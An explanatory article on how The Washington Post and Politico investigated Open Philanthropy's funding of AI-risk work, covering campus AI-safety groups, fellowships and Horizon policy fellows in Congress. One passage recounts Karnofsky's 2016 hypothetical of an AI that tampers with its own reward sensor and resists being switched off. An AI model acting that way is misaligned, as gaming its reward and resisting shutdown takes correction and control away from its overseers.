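# Journalists' investigations of Open Philanthropy's funding of AI-risk work

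## Open Philanthropy and its turn to AI risk before 2023

Open Philanthropy, known since November 2025 as Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaking foundation. It gives away money mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The largest share has gone to global health. From 2015 the foundation also funded work on existential risk from artificial intelligence, which is the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. It probably became the world's largest funder of such work. In 2023 reporters at The Washington Post and Politico traced its money to university student groups and to policy staff in Washington. Much of the information they used was already public, because the foundation publishes most of its grants and many of its reasons for making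 them.

### Donors and structure

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Tuna and Moskovitz set up their own foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy says they intended to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case *Good Ventures*, Tuna admired GiveWell's methods and began to support it. The two organizations then searched together for causes worth funding, and called this joint work first GiveWell Labs and later the Open Philanthropy Project. The project became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

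Good Ventures holds money but has no employees, and Open Philanthropy's staff choose the grants. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, from the organization's last years under that name, lists Tuna as chair of both its boards and Moskovitz as a member of both. The couple fund most of the grants and also cover the running costs.

Legally, Open Philanthropy only recommends a grant, and another body pays it. From mid-2015 that body was usually a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose donor proposes gifts while the charity keeps the final say. According to Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosted the fund. Tax returns are therefore a poor guide to where the money ended up. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, cites a 2017 return in which Good Ventures reported about $188 million in expenses, and $172 million of its giving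 went to the Silicon Valley foundation. To find the final recipients, reporters had to use the donors' own grants databases.

### How the foundation chooses and publishes a grant

Helen Toner described the grantmaking procedure in *Our Grantmaking So Far* while she was managing it. A program officer, usually a specialist in one cause, hears of an opportunity or looks for one. The officer collects the basic facts (the sum, what it would pay for, who else might fund it, what could go wrong) and asks senior colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". The officer and applicant put serious time into the details only after that permission is given, and the officer needs a second approval before recommending the grant. Applicants do not need a track record or a demonstrable body of evidence. This differs greatly from GiveWell's practice, and Toner presented the difference as deliberate,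 because a small number of well-informed people can take risks that a larger group would struggle to agree on.

In March 2017 Toner added what the foundation calls the 50/40/10 rule. Under this rule, senior staff should understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, they need only be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent is at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks.

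Once the foundation approves a grant, its communications team drafts a short public page, which the officer approves and the recipient sometimes reviews. "We publish almost all of our grants," Open Philanthropy writes in *Our process for publishing grant pages*. It lists as exceptions grants whose disclosure could endanger people, help political opponents or go against a recipient's wish for privacy. Some pages appear late, and some combine many small grants, such as those from the fellowship for university organizers. In 2023 the foundation stopped naming most individual recipients and edited some older pages to match.

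Anyone adding up the AI money from the database's downloadable file could also miss most of the grants. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis done as a work trial at the research group Epoch, counts 107 grants under the AI heading on the website but three in the downloadable file. The file kept only one label per grant, so a large AI grant could be listed there as "Longtermism", the foundation's heading for work on the very long-run future.

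### Effective altruism and the first AI grants

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Scholars at Oxford formalized it. One of its founding observations is that some charities help a hundred or even a thousand times as many people as others for the same money. *Introduction to effective altruism*, the movement's primer, gives the distribution of 200 million malaria nets and academic research on the future of AI as examples of its work. Global health and poverty came first in Open Philanthropy's budget. Its database shows $25 million in June 2015 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and about $22.8 million in January 2016 for the Against Malaria Foundation.

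GiveWell staff were discussing AI years before any grant was made for it. Open Philanthropy lists a conversation in February 2011 with the Singularity Institute, a small group worried about superhuman AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others the same year with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor. The talks took place partly because GiveWell's audience kept showing interest in MIRI. Karnofsky published a critical assessment of the institute in 2012 and took part in a further discussion in 2013. Open Philanthropy made its first grant under the AI heading in August 2015, giving $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for a program of academic research grants funded mostly by Elon Musk.

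### Karnofsky's case in 2016

On May 6, 2016, the foundation announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) said the concern was "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued for funding work on it by applying the three tests the foundation used for every cause.

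The first test was importance, and Karnofsky's assessment of it depended heavily on when he expected transformative AI to arrive. He put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1 percent or more with high robustness. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if someone misused a very powerful technology or if a system pursued a badly specified goal. To illustrate the second risk, he described a system that learns by maximizing a numerical reward. If it became capable enough, it could tamper with its own reward sensor so that the sensor always showed the maximum, and then resist being switched off. Tests might miss this behavior because it might emerge only when the system had wide access to the world. Karnofsky thought a catastrophe of this kind unlikely overall, but he reasoned in terms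 of expected value, in which a small probability multiplied by very large stakes can outweigh a likelier but smaller benefit. By that measure, he ranked AI above anything else the foundation had examined in US policy.

When he assessed how neglected these risks were, he found plenty of AI research but very little of it aimed at them. Most of the few organizations working on them had ties to effective altruism. He knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had by then turned to OpenAI.

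His main reservation had long been tractability, meaning whether anyone could do useful work yet. He had once assumed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be wasted. He changed his mind because of the 20-year possibility and conversations about specific open problems, such as how a system can learn what people value. He also argued that even if the early research came to nothing, it would help to build a community of people able to do the later research. He therefore planned grants for "pipeline building", including fellowships, from the start, seven years before reporters described the results.

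Later critics could have used several passages in the post. Karnofsky set aside job losses and inequality because he thought these risks would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. He thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do harm, and worried that people paid to talk about misuse would have an incentive to stir up alarm, which could lead to such regulation. He also acknowledged that he might be thinking inside an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. As a partial check, the foundation had asked 35 researchers and students outside its circle for a conversation. Of the 25 who agreed, most were fairly supportive, but a few prominent researchers whom it expected to be highly skeptical declined. This weakened the check, since they were the people most likely to disagree. *Evolution of my views on potential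 risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published in September, described how his own views had changed.

### Spending on AI and on global health up to 2022

Karnofsky called the 2016 decision a bet of senior staff time more than of money, and the spending figures for some years afterward support that. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity within the movement, roughly estimated that all effective altruist donors gave $416 million in 2019. Global health received $185 million (44 percent) and AI risk $40 million (10 percent). About $105 million of the health money came from other donors, leaving about $80 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

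The foundation's annual reviews extend the health figures to 2022. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger puts the 2022 figure at $350 million. Neither review gives a total for AI, but subtracting each year's GiveWell figure from that year's total giving gives an upper limit on AI spending.

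| Period | All Open Philanthropy grants | Global health | Left for all other causes, AI included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, yearly average | about $260 million | about $80 million | about $180 million |
| 2021 | about $400 million | $300 million | about $100 million |
| 2022 | over $650 million | $350 million | about $300 million |

For 2021 and 2022, the health column counts only support for GiveWell's recommendations. The last column also covers biosecurity, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes, and for 2022 it probably includes $150 million that the foundation passed to programs at other foundations. AI spending was well below the totals in that column, but it did rise. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* finds an average increase of about $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. This trend fits the data poorly, with the year accounting for 42 percent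 of the variation, because the foundation often commits several years' money at once. A chart in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* shows that AI received the most money of any catastrophic risk in most years, ahead of biosecurity.

Up to 2021, Open Philanthropy's AI funding was in addition to its health funding, which was also growing fast. Berger says that through 2022 roughly 70 percent of funding went to global health and wellbeing, a portfolio that also includes animal welfare and science, and 30 percent to longtermist causes, including AI. Longtermism is the view that effects on people who will live far in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He attributes the limits on longtermist spending mostly to a shortage of good things to fund.

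In 2022, the foundation's available assets lost almost half their value. Its health grants fell $150 million short of the tentative plan of $500 million, while its longtermist grants grew. Berger attributes the health cut to the stock market and does not describe it as a transfer to AI. But he wrote that the losses made trade-offs between causes "much more direct", and the foundation began to reconsider how it divided its money. The claim that AI displaced global health is better supported from this point on than for earlier years.

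### Two explanations of the change

By the end of this period, AI was close to the top of the movement's priorities. 80,000 Hours ranked it above global health in 2018, and in the 2022 survey of effective altruists, AI risk and global poverty received the highest ratings of any cause (Elsey 2024, *EA Survey*). There are two common explanations for this. One is that people found the arguments and the progress of AI convincing, and funding followed. The other is that a few very rich donors made AI risk attractive to work on, with salaries, fellowships and standing, and people's opinions changed as a result.

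The two explanations predict different sequences. If persuasion came first, people should become interested without being paid to, and funding should grow after opinions change. If the donors led, large grants should come before the recruits, and views should shift most among people whose careers depend on the grants.

The earliest steps are consistent with Open Philanthropy having been persuaded to work on AI risk. GiveWell's readers were asking about MIRI, and GiveWell's staff were holding meetings, years before the 2015 grant. Later, budgets also lagged behind opinion. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, participants wanted 28 percent of its money and labor to go to AI, while 80,000 Hours guessed that the actual share was 13 percent. The participants wanted 9 percent to go to global poverty, which actually received 30 percent. In a 2019 survey, AI made up 18 percent of the work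 reported by the most committed respondents, and global poverty made up 6 percent.

By 2019, however, Open Philanthropy had been funding AI work for four years, with the stated aim of increasing the number of people in it. Staff of longtermist organizations were heavily represented at the 2020 meeting, and 80,000 Hours has received Open Philanthropy grants. Surveys this late therefore cannot show whether respondents' views came from conviction or from the funding. There is also earlier evidence about donors. In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued that money for effective altruism, especially for longtermist work and for building the movement, had grown faster than the number of people interested, and predicted a shortage of staff to spend it. In 2022 the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a second large donor. It had given out $160 million by September, perhaps half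 or more of it to longtermist causes, before the exchange collapsed in November.

The two explanations can also describe successive stages. Judging by his own posts, Karnofsky changed his mind first, and he was one of the few people whose change of mind could determine how a fortune was spent. The grants then paid for others to enter the field.

Criticism of the change appeared in print well before newspapers took it up. Rachel Sadoff's 2020 student essay, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, noted that ranking AI above global health strengthened an existing complaint that the movement gives too much weight to numbers and too little to justice. In a November 2022 essay for Wired, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued that wealthy backers of effective altruism, including Bankman-Fried, were steering AI research toward speculative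 catastrophes and ever more general systems, at the expense of people whom existing systems already harm. Karnofsky's 2016 post supports her description of the priority given to catastrophe, since he ranked it above other harms and explained why. Grant totals alone cannot show whether the money also drew researchers away from present-day harms.

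## The Washington Post on student groups, July 2023

On July 5, 2023, The Washington Post published *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, Nitasha Tiku's investigation of how Open Philanthropy and other rich donors were drawing university students into AI safety. AI safety here means research and policy work aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Tiku (2023) used Stanford as her main example.

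The Washington Post began its report with a freshman course on preventing human extinction. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped develop it in 2018 and taught it with Steve Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine. The course covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some worried more about AI becoming as intelligent as people and destroying humanity. Open Philanthropy later gave the two men more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research, hosts an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

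So at least some Stanford students feared extinction by AI before the foundation paid for the initiative. They may still have gotten the idea from effective altruists, who already had a group on campus.

Tiku gives two counts of student groups and does not reconcile them. She writes that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over the previous year and a half, including Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech, and that students on an Open Philanthropy fellowship led many of them. Elsewhere she writes that the foundation had helped support "dozens" of such clubs in the past year.

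### From an introductory talk to a job

Gabriel Mukobi, the student organizer at the center of the article, was 23 and had just graduated from Stanford. When he first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe and cared mainly about animal welfare. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 advances in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, in a blog post with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, the roots represented the most promising of them, and the trunk represented the pipeline through which he would "funnel" them. He also wrote that, to protect the group's reputation, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors."

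The pipeline Tiku described began with a 30-minute introductory talk, which Mukobi advertised to Stanford mailing lists with an offer of free boba tea. His email mentioned human extinction but neither effective altruism nor longtermism. The talk led to a student-run seminar that counted for course credit. In reading groups, students discussed recent papers and got free copies of books such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The clubs also taught machine learning, and for more formal study students could use AI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that an OpenAI employee had developed. About 100 students had completed the Stanford group's introductory and intermediate discussions by the time Tiku wrote.

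A committed student could then become a paid organizer through Open Philanthropy's new university fellowship, which offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year and a further $14,500 toward health insurance. The fellowship would also cover up to $100,000 a year in group expenses. Students could attend free three-day workshops on existential risk run by the Global Challenges Project, with all expenses paid. The clubs also helped members find jobs at AI start-ups or AI safety nonprofits.

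Tiku did not follow anyone through the whole sequence. Mukobi himself had come in through the effective altruism club and was going on to a master's degree in computer science. Tiku's account shows that each step existed, but not how many students went from one to the next.

### The sums

Aaron Gertler, an Open Philanthropy employee, replied the next day in *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), a thread that a user called Lizka had started on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He thanked Tiku for letting the foundation respond to several points before publication. He disputed none of her numbers, but he added information that changes what a reader should conclude from them.

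The largest figure was "nearly half a billion dollars", which Tiku said was going into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. She wrote that it had funded think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions and research, among other things. Gertler confirmed the sum as the foundation's total AI spending over eight years, if one counts its grants for effective altruism and existential risk as partly AI spending. Under 5 percent had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which is less than about $25 million, or some $3 million a year. The sentence before that figure in Tiku's article is about philanthropists recruiting "an army of elite college students", so a reader could easily think the half a billion dollars was spent on recruiting students.

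The fellowship figures were maximums. A student could get close to $80,000 only by taking a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and Gertler wrote that most organizers received much less. Nearly all groups also had budgets far below $100,000. As a typical case, he gave one American organizer's budget: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in total. The foundation chose that example, however, and Gertler gave no average or range, either of which is hard to work out from the foundation's combined grant pages.

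Tiku also wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted its recruits to take jobs at leading companies and "agitate for change from the inside". Karnofsky's 2016 post supports the idea of a deliberate pipeline, since he planned fellowships to build up a community of researchers. Tiku quotes no person or document to support the claim that Open Philanthropy wanted recruits to agitate.

Readers on the forum disagreed about whether the article was fair. Nathan Young called it "within tolerance" and fairly supportive. Jeff Kaufman thought the wording was slanted because Tiku called rogue AI "purely hypothetical" when human extinction from autonomous weapons is hypothetical too. He also objected to her describing students as putting rogue AI ahead of other threats, which he thought implied that more concern about one threat meant less about the others.

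### Whether AI risk crowds out present-day harms

The main critics quoted in the article assumed that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying about AI risk leaves less for other harms. "The conversation is just hijacked," Timnit Gebru told Tiku, repeating the complaint in her Wired essay. She and other AI ethicists said the neglected harms included racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models trained on artists' work without payment. They said the movement also drowned out calls for remedies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disliked the movement because he thought stoking fears about AI risk would slow the technology down.

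Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, answered that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. In his view, both it and the catastrophic risks arise when AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had concentrated on catastrophic risks because others neglected them as speculative, and he compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus. In the forum thread, Gertler added that nobody thinks worrying about large-scale sea level rise distracts from the harm extreme weather does today. He expected some of the same guardrails to work against both kinds of AI harm.

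The common-root argument covers only some of the cases. A mortgage model that discriminates by race may well be doing something its designers did not want. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them is doing what it meant to do, and so is a government that uses AI for surveillance. Better methods for making AI follow its designers' intentions would not help the artists or the people under surveillance, and could make the surveillance more effective. Gertler's climate comparison shows that a person can consistently care about both near and distant harms, but it does not address Gebru's complaint, which was about how much attention each actually gets.

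Testing her charge would require figures on, for example, whether news coverage, research money or hiring for work on present-day harms fell, or grew more slowly, as AI safety expanded. Neither side offered any. Tiku reports that effective altruists shifted their priorities from global poverty toward rogue AI, and Mukobi's own concern moved from animal welfare to AI, but neither shift was away from the present-day harms of AI.

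### Other reasons for the interest

Tiku reports many reasons for students' interest that were unrelated to grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and discussion of AI safety "exploded". In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google to warn about AI, and Mukobi heard students talking about the subject in the halls of the computer science building.

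The professors' views were shifting too. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive, and told Tiku that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat and ruled out an AI takeover of the world's computers for 20 or 30 years. But ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety. A postdoctoral fellow was about to teach alignment, the study of how to give AI systems human values, as a regular Stanford computer science class.

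The groups began to appear around the start of 2022, and Mukobi announced his that summer, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why they were founded, though it could well explain why people came. The grants had helped to put organizers in place before the public became interested. Mukobi used the news as it arrived. After Bengio signed the letter, for example, he sent Stanford students another email full of links to warnings about AI.

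In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes some of this growth to advanced language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. 80,000 Hours does such recruitment itself, with Open Philanthropy's money.

### Whether campus groups produce researchers

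Open Philanthropy ran two surveys on what had brought people into the field. The first, in late 2020, was by invitation only. Staff and advisers chose people who were doing or considering longtermist work and whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and 217 of the 242 invited took part. Respondents reported what had most increased their expected good effect on the world. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) reports that organizations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit among 34 influences named in the survey, books and other writing 20 to 30 percent, and local groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 percent. But when an open question asked for the few largest influences, respondents named groups more often than any other item on the list. University groups received 65 to 75 percent of the credit for groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received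 40 to 55 percent, which supports Tiku's emphasis on elite schools.

The second survey, in 2023, asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 60 percent named at least one program or organization her team at the foundation was funding.

| Influence among a respondent's top four, 2023 | Share | Respondents |
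|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Open Philanthropy itself | 4% | 14 |

The respondents included policy staff, people who run recruitment programs and students at the start of their careers, so the 25 percent figure does not describe researchers alone. Bergal also warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations under study. Because the funder was asking the questions, people may have had its grantees in mind when they answered.

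A deeper problem is that both surveys reached people who had stayed. Rose calls the 2020 data mostly "success stories", with very little on people who started on this path and left, or whom the groups put off. Such a sample can't show what fraction of club members end up in the field. Nor can respondents know what they would have done without the club. Comparing students whom a workshop narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give better evidence of its effect.

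An estimate by 80,000 Hours shows how much depends on that unknown. BlueDot Impact, a grantee that runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of these people around 10 percent more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. At 1 percent, the estimate would be about ten careers, and at 50 percent, nearly 500.

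The personal accounts that Bergal collected, and admits to cherry-picking, suggest that the effect varies widely. Gabriel Wu's path resembles the pipeline Tiku described. He received a copy of *The Precipice* as a Harvard freshman, joined a weekly dining-hall discussion of existential risk, attended a long workshop and a technical bootcamp, ran the Harvard AI safety group and ended up doing alignment research at OpenAI. He thinks the group's encouragement made a real difference. Adam Kaufman, now at the nonprofit Redwood Research, already believed before he got to Harvard that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, but the group there persuaded him to work on it. Two of the foundation's staff describe smaller effects. Catherine Brewer guesses that her friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, and Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have entered AI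 governance anyway, only more slowly. In several of these cases, the money seems to have helped people who were already interested in the field take jobs in it.

The Stanford activity led to MATS, a research training program that students there started as a part-time project. It was first called SERI MATS, after the Stanford initiative. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

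The surveys were also too early to show how well the university fellowship Tiku's article focused on had worked. Most of the influences reported in the first survey dated from 2015 to 2018, and the second mainly covered 2020 to 2022. Spending has since grown, and Bergal's team, at what is now Coefficient Giving, gave away over $150 million in 2025, though the program also pays for fellowships, conferences and careers advice as well as student groups.

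### A study of the community's culture

Tiku also spoke to Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, who said the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. Ahmed and colleagues examined those structures in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge, and they looked at its web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Newcomers learn from the forums what counts as a good argument, then write papers and forecasts for the same readers, and carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

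Edwards similarly told Tiku that forum authors revise their posts in response to comments, much as in peer review, but without academic experts to check them. Mukobi's plan to avoid "unaligned" professors is consistent with this separation from academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same separation and suggests that researchers who escaped academia's problems may also have lost some of its strengths.

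*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the First Monday study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. Such observation can show how ideas and reputations circulate among participants, but neither it nor interviews like Tiku's can show how many of them joined because of a grant. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study gives little basis for judging whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

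The study was reviewed in an unusual way. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue it appeared in, told Justin Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that she had gathered papers about power that were hard to get published. She said the contributors reviewed one another's work. This is similar to the arrangement Edwards criticized on the forums.

In the same interview, Ahmed said some computer science professors outside the community had used money from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to buy out a semester of teaching and do research on AI safety. She said they thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

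## Politico on policy fellows and think tanks, September to December 2023

The Washington Post's account of the talent pipeline stopped at students' first jobs. In the autumn of 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding policy staff inside government in Washington and the think tanks that advise them. A Senate aide may be able to change the wording of a bill, so this funding could affect policy more directly than money for student clubs.

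In September, Politico's Laurie Clarke reported on the influence that people who feared an AI catastrophe had on British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Politico's Brendan Bordelon made a similar point in October, in one sentence of an article otherwise about the United States. He wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but named no researcher or grant to support the claim.

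### The Horizon fellows

Bordelon's main article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared on October 13, 2023. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in policy jobs, usually for a year or two. According to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022.

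He reported that nearly $3 million was set aside for the first fellows. Open Philanthropy lists the exact amount as $2,869,940 and names 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution, and three went to federal agencies. Two went to the Senate, where one joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other joined a Commerce subcommittee. The grant averages about $191,000 per fellow, including training and other costs.

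The Senate placements mattered more by October 2023 because Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

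It is less clear what the fellows did in these offices. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills." He cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' activities. Open Philanthropy had used the same words in a general description of congressional work in its 2021 call for applicants, written before the first fellow started.

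Young's spokesperson told Bordelon that the office's fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking." A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said their own staff supervised the fellows. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Bordelon did not identify any bill provision that a fellow had written.

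### How an outside body can pay

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law, lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government." Lazzaro (2023) repeated the claim four days later in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The claim is right about federal agencies, at least for nonprofits that qualify, but probably wrong about the offices of senators and representatives.

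The law, as printed in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lets a university, a nonprofit or certain other bodies lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. The definition of "federal agency" covers the executive branch, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but does not mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' own offices. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the Library of Congress, and Bordelon does not cite any decision to add congressional offices.

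Donors do not always bear the cost of IPA assignments. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University to the Biden White House on one. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, private money may not subsidize the Senate's official work, but a senator may take a fellow with an outside salary if the program is mainly for the fellow's education. The senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. A fellow whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. In the House, fellows' duties should not benefit their sponsors, but there was no disclosure rule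 when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined the system in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. POGO reviewed 2,014 Senate forms on file in April 2016 and found that about 27 percent did not identify who was paying the fellow.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton of POGO told Bordelon that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. He described the Horizon program as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress." David Skaggs, a former congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that only seemed independent.

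Whether the fellowships broke the Senate rule depends on what counts as a funder's "interest". If the word means a financial stake, the critics need to show that Open Philanthropy or its donors stood to make money. If it also covers policy aims, the same objection applies to almost any foundation that sends experts on its own subject. The committee's guidance does not define the word, and Bordelon reported no ruling against any of the offices.

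Skaggs's complaint about secrecy fits the later funding better than the first grant. Open Philanthropy had published the sum, the fellows' names and their hosts for 2022. But its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since, saying the figure was "in flux". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget came from the foundation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, puts Horizon's 2022 revenue at $11.9 million, about four times the first fellowship grant, but does not list the donors.

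Levine also stressed Horizon's independence. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and that even then the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 call for applicants, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that "outside advisors will help us review and evaluate applications" and promised to introduce fellows to hiring managers. The consultants may have done all of this under the foundation's name, but to applicants the program would have appeared to be run by Open Philanthropy.

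Zwetsloot said the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen for belief in long-term AI risks. Bordelon countered with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. According to the document, the program was open to people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." It also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." By October 2023, Horizon's page no longer had the language about shared interests.

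The two passages are compatible, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it small. But a program that selects for interest in a subject will tend to attract people who think the subject is important, and the fellows then bring that priority to their offices without any instruction from the funder. This can happen even if Zwetsloot is right that Horizon does not promote particular policies.

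### The comparison with company money

Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other organizations also fund congressional fellows. Bordelon (2023), *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, published on December 3, covers one of them, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress for 50 years. AAAS had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds". Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and took one of the AAAS fellows as well.

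The idea had come from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive. He pitched it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and AAAS said the companies had no part in choosing or placing fellows.

The companies had a more obvious commercial interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy did, but the AAAS program may comply with the Senate rule more easily. The companies provided 35 percent of the funding, so they did not "primarily" fund it, whereas a fellow whose salary came almost entirely from one couple's foundation could fall under the rule's wording about a single individual. TechCongress, a third program, avoided the problem by giving up corporate money. It also avoided fellowships on a single technology, and its founder, Travis Moore, called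 it a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI.

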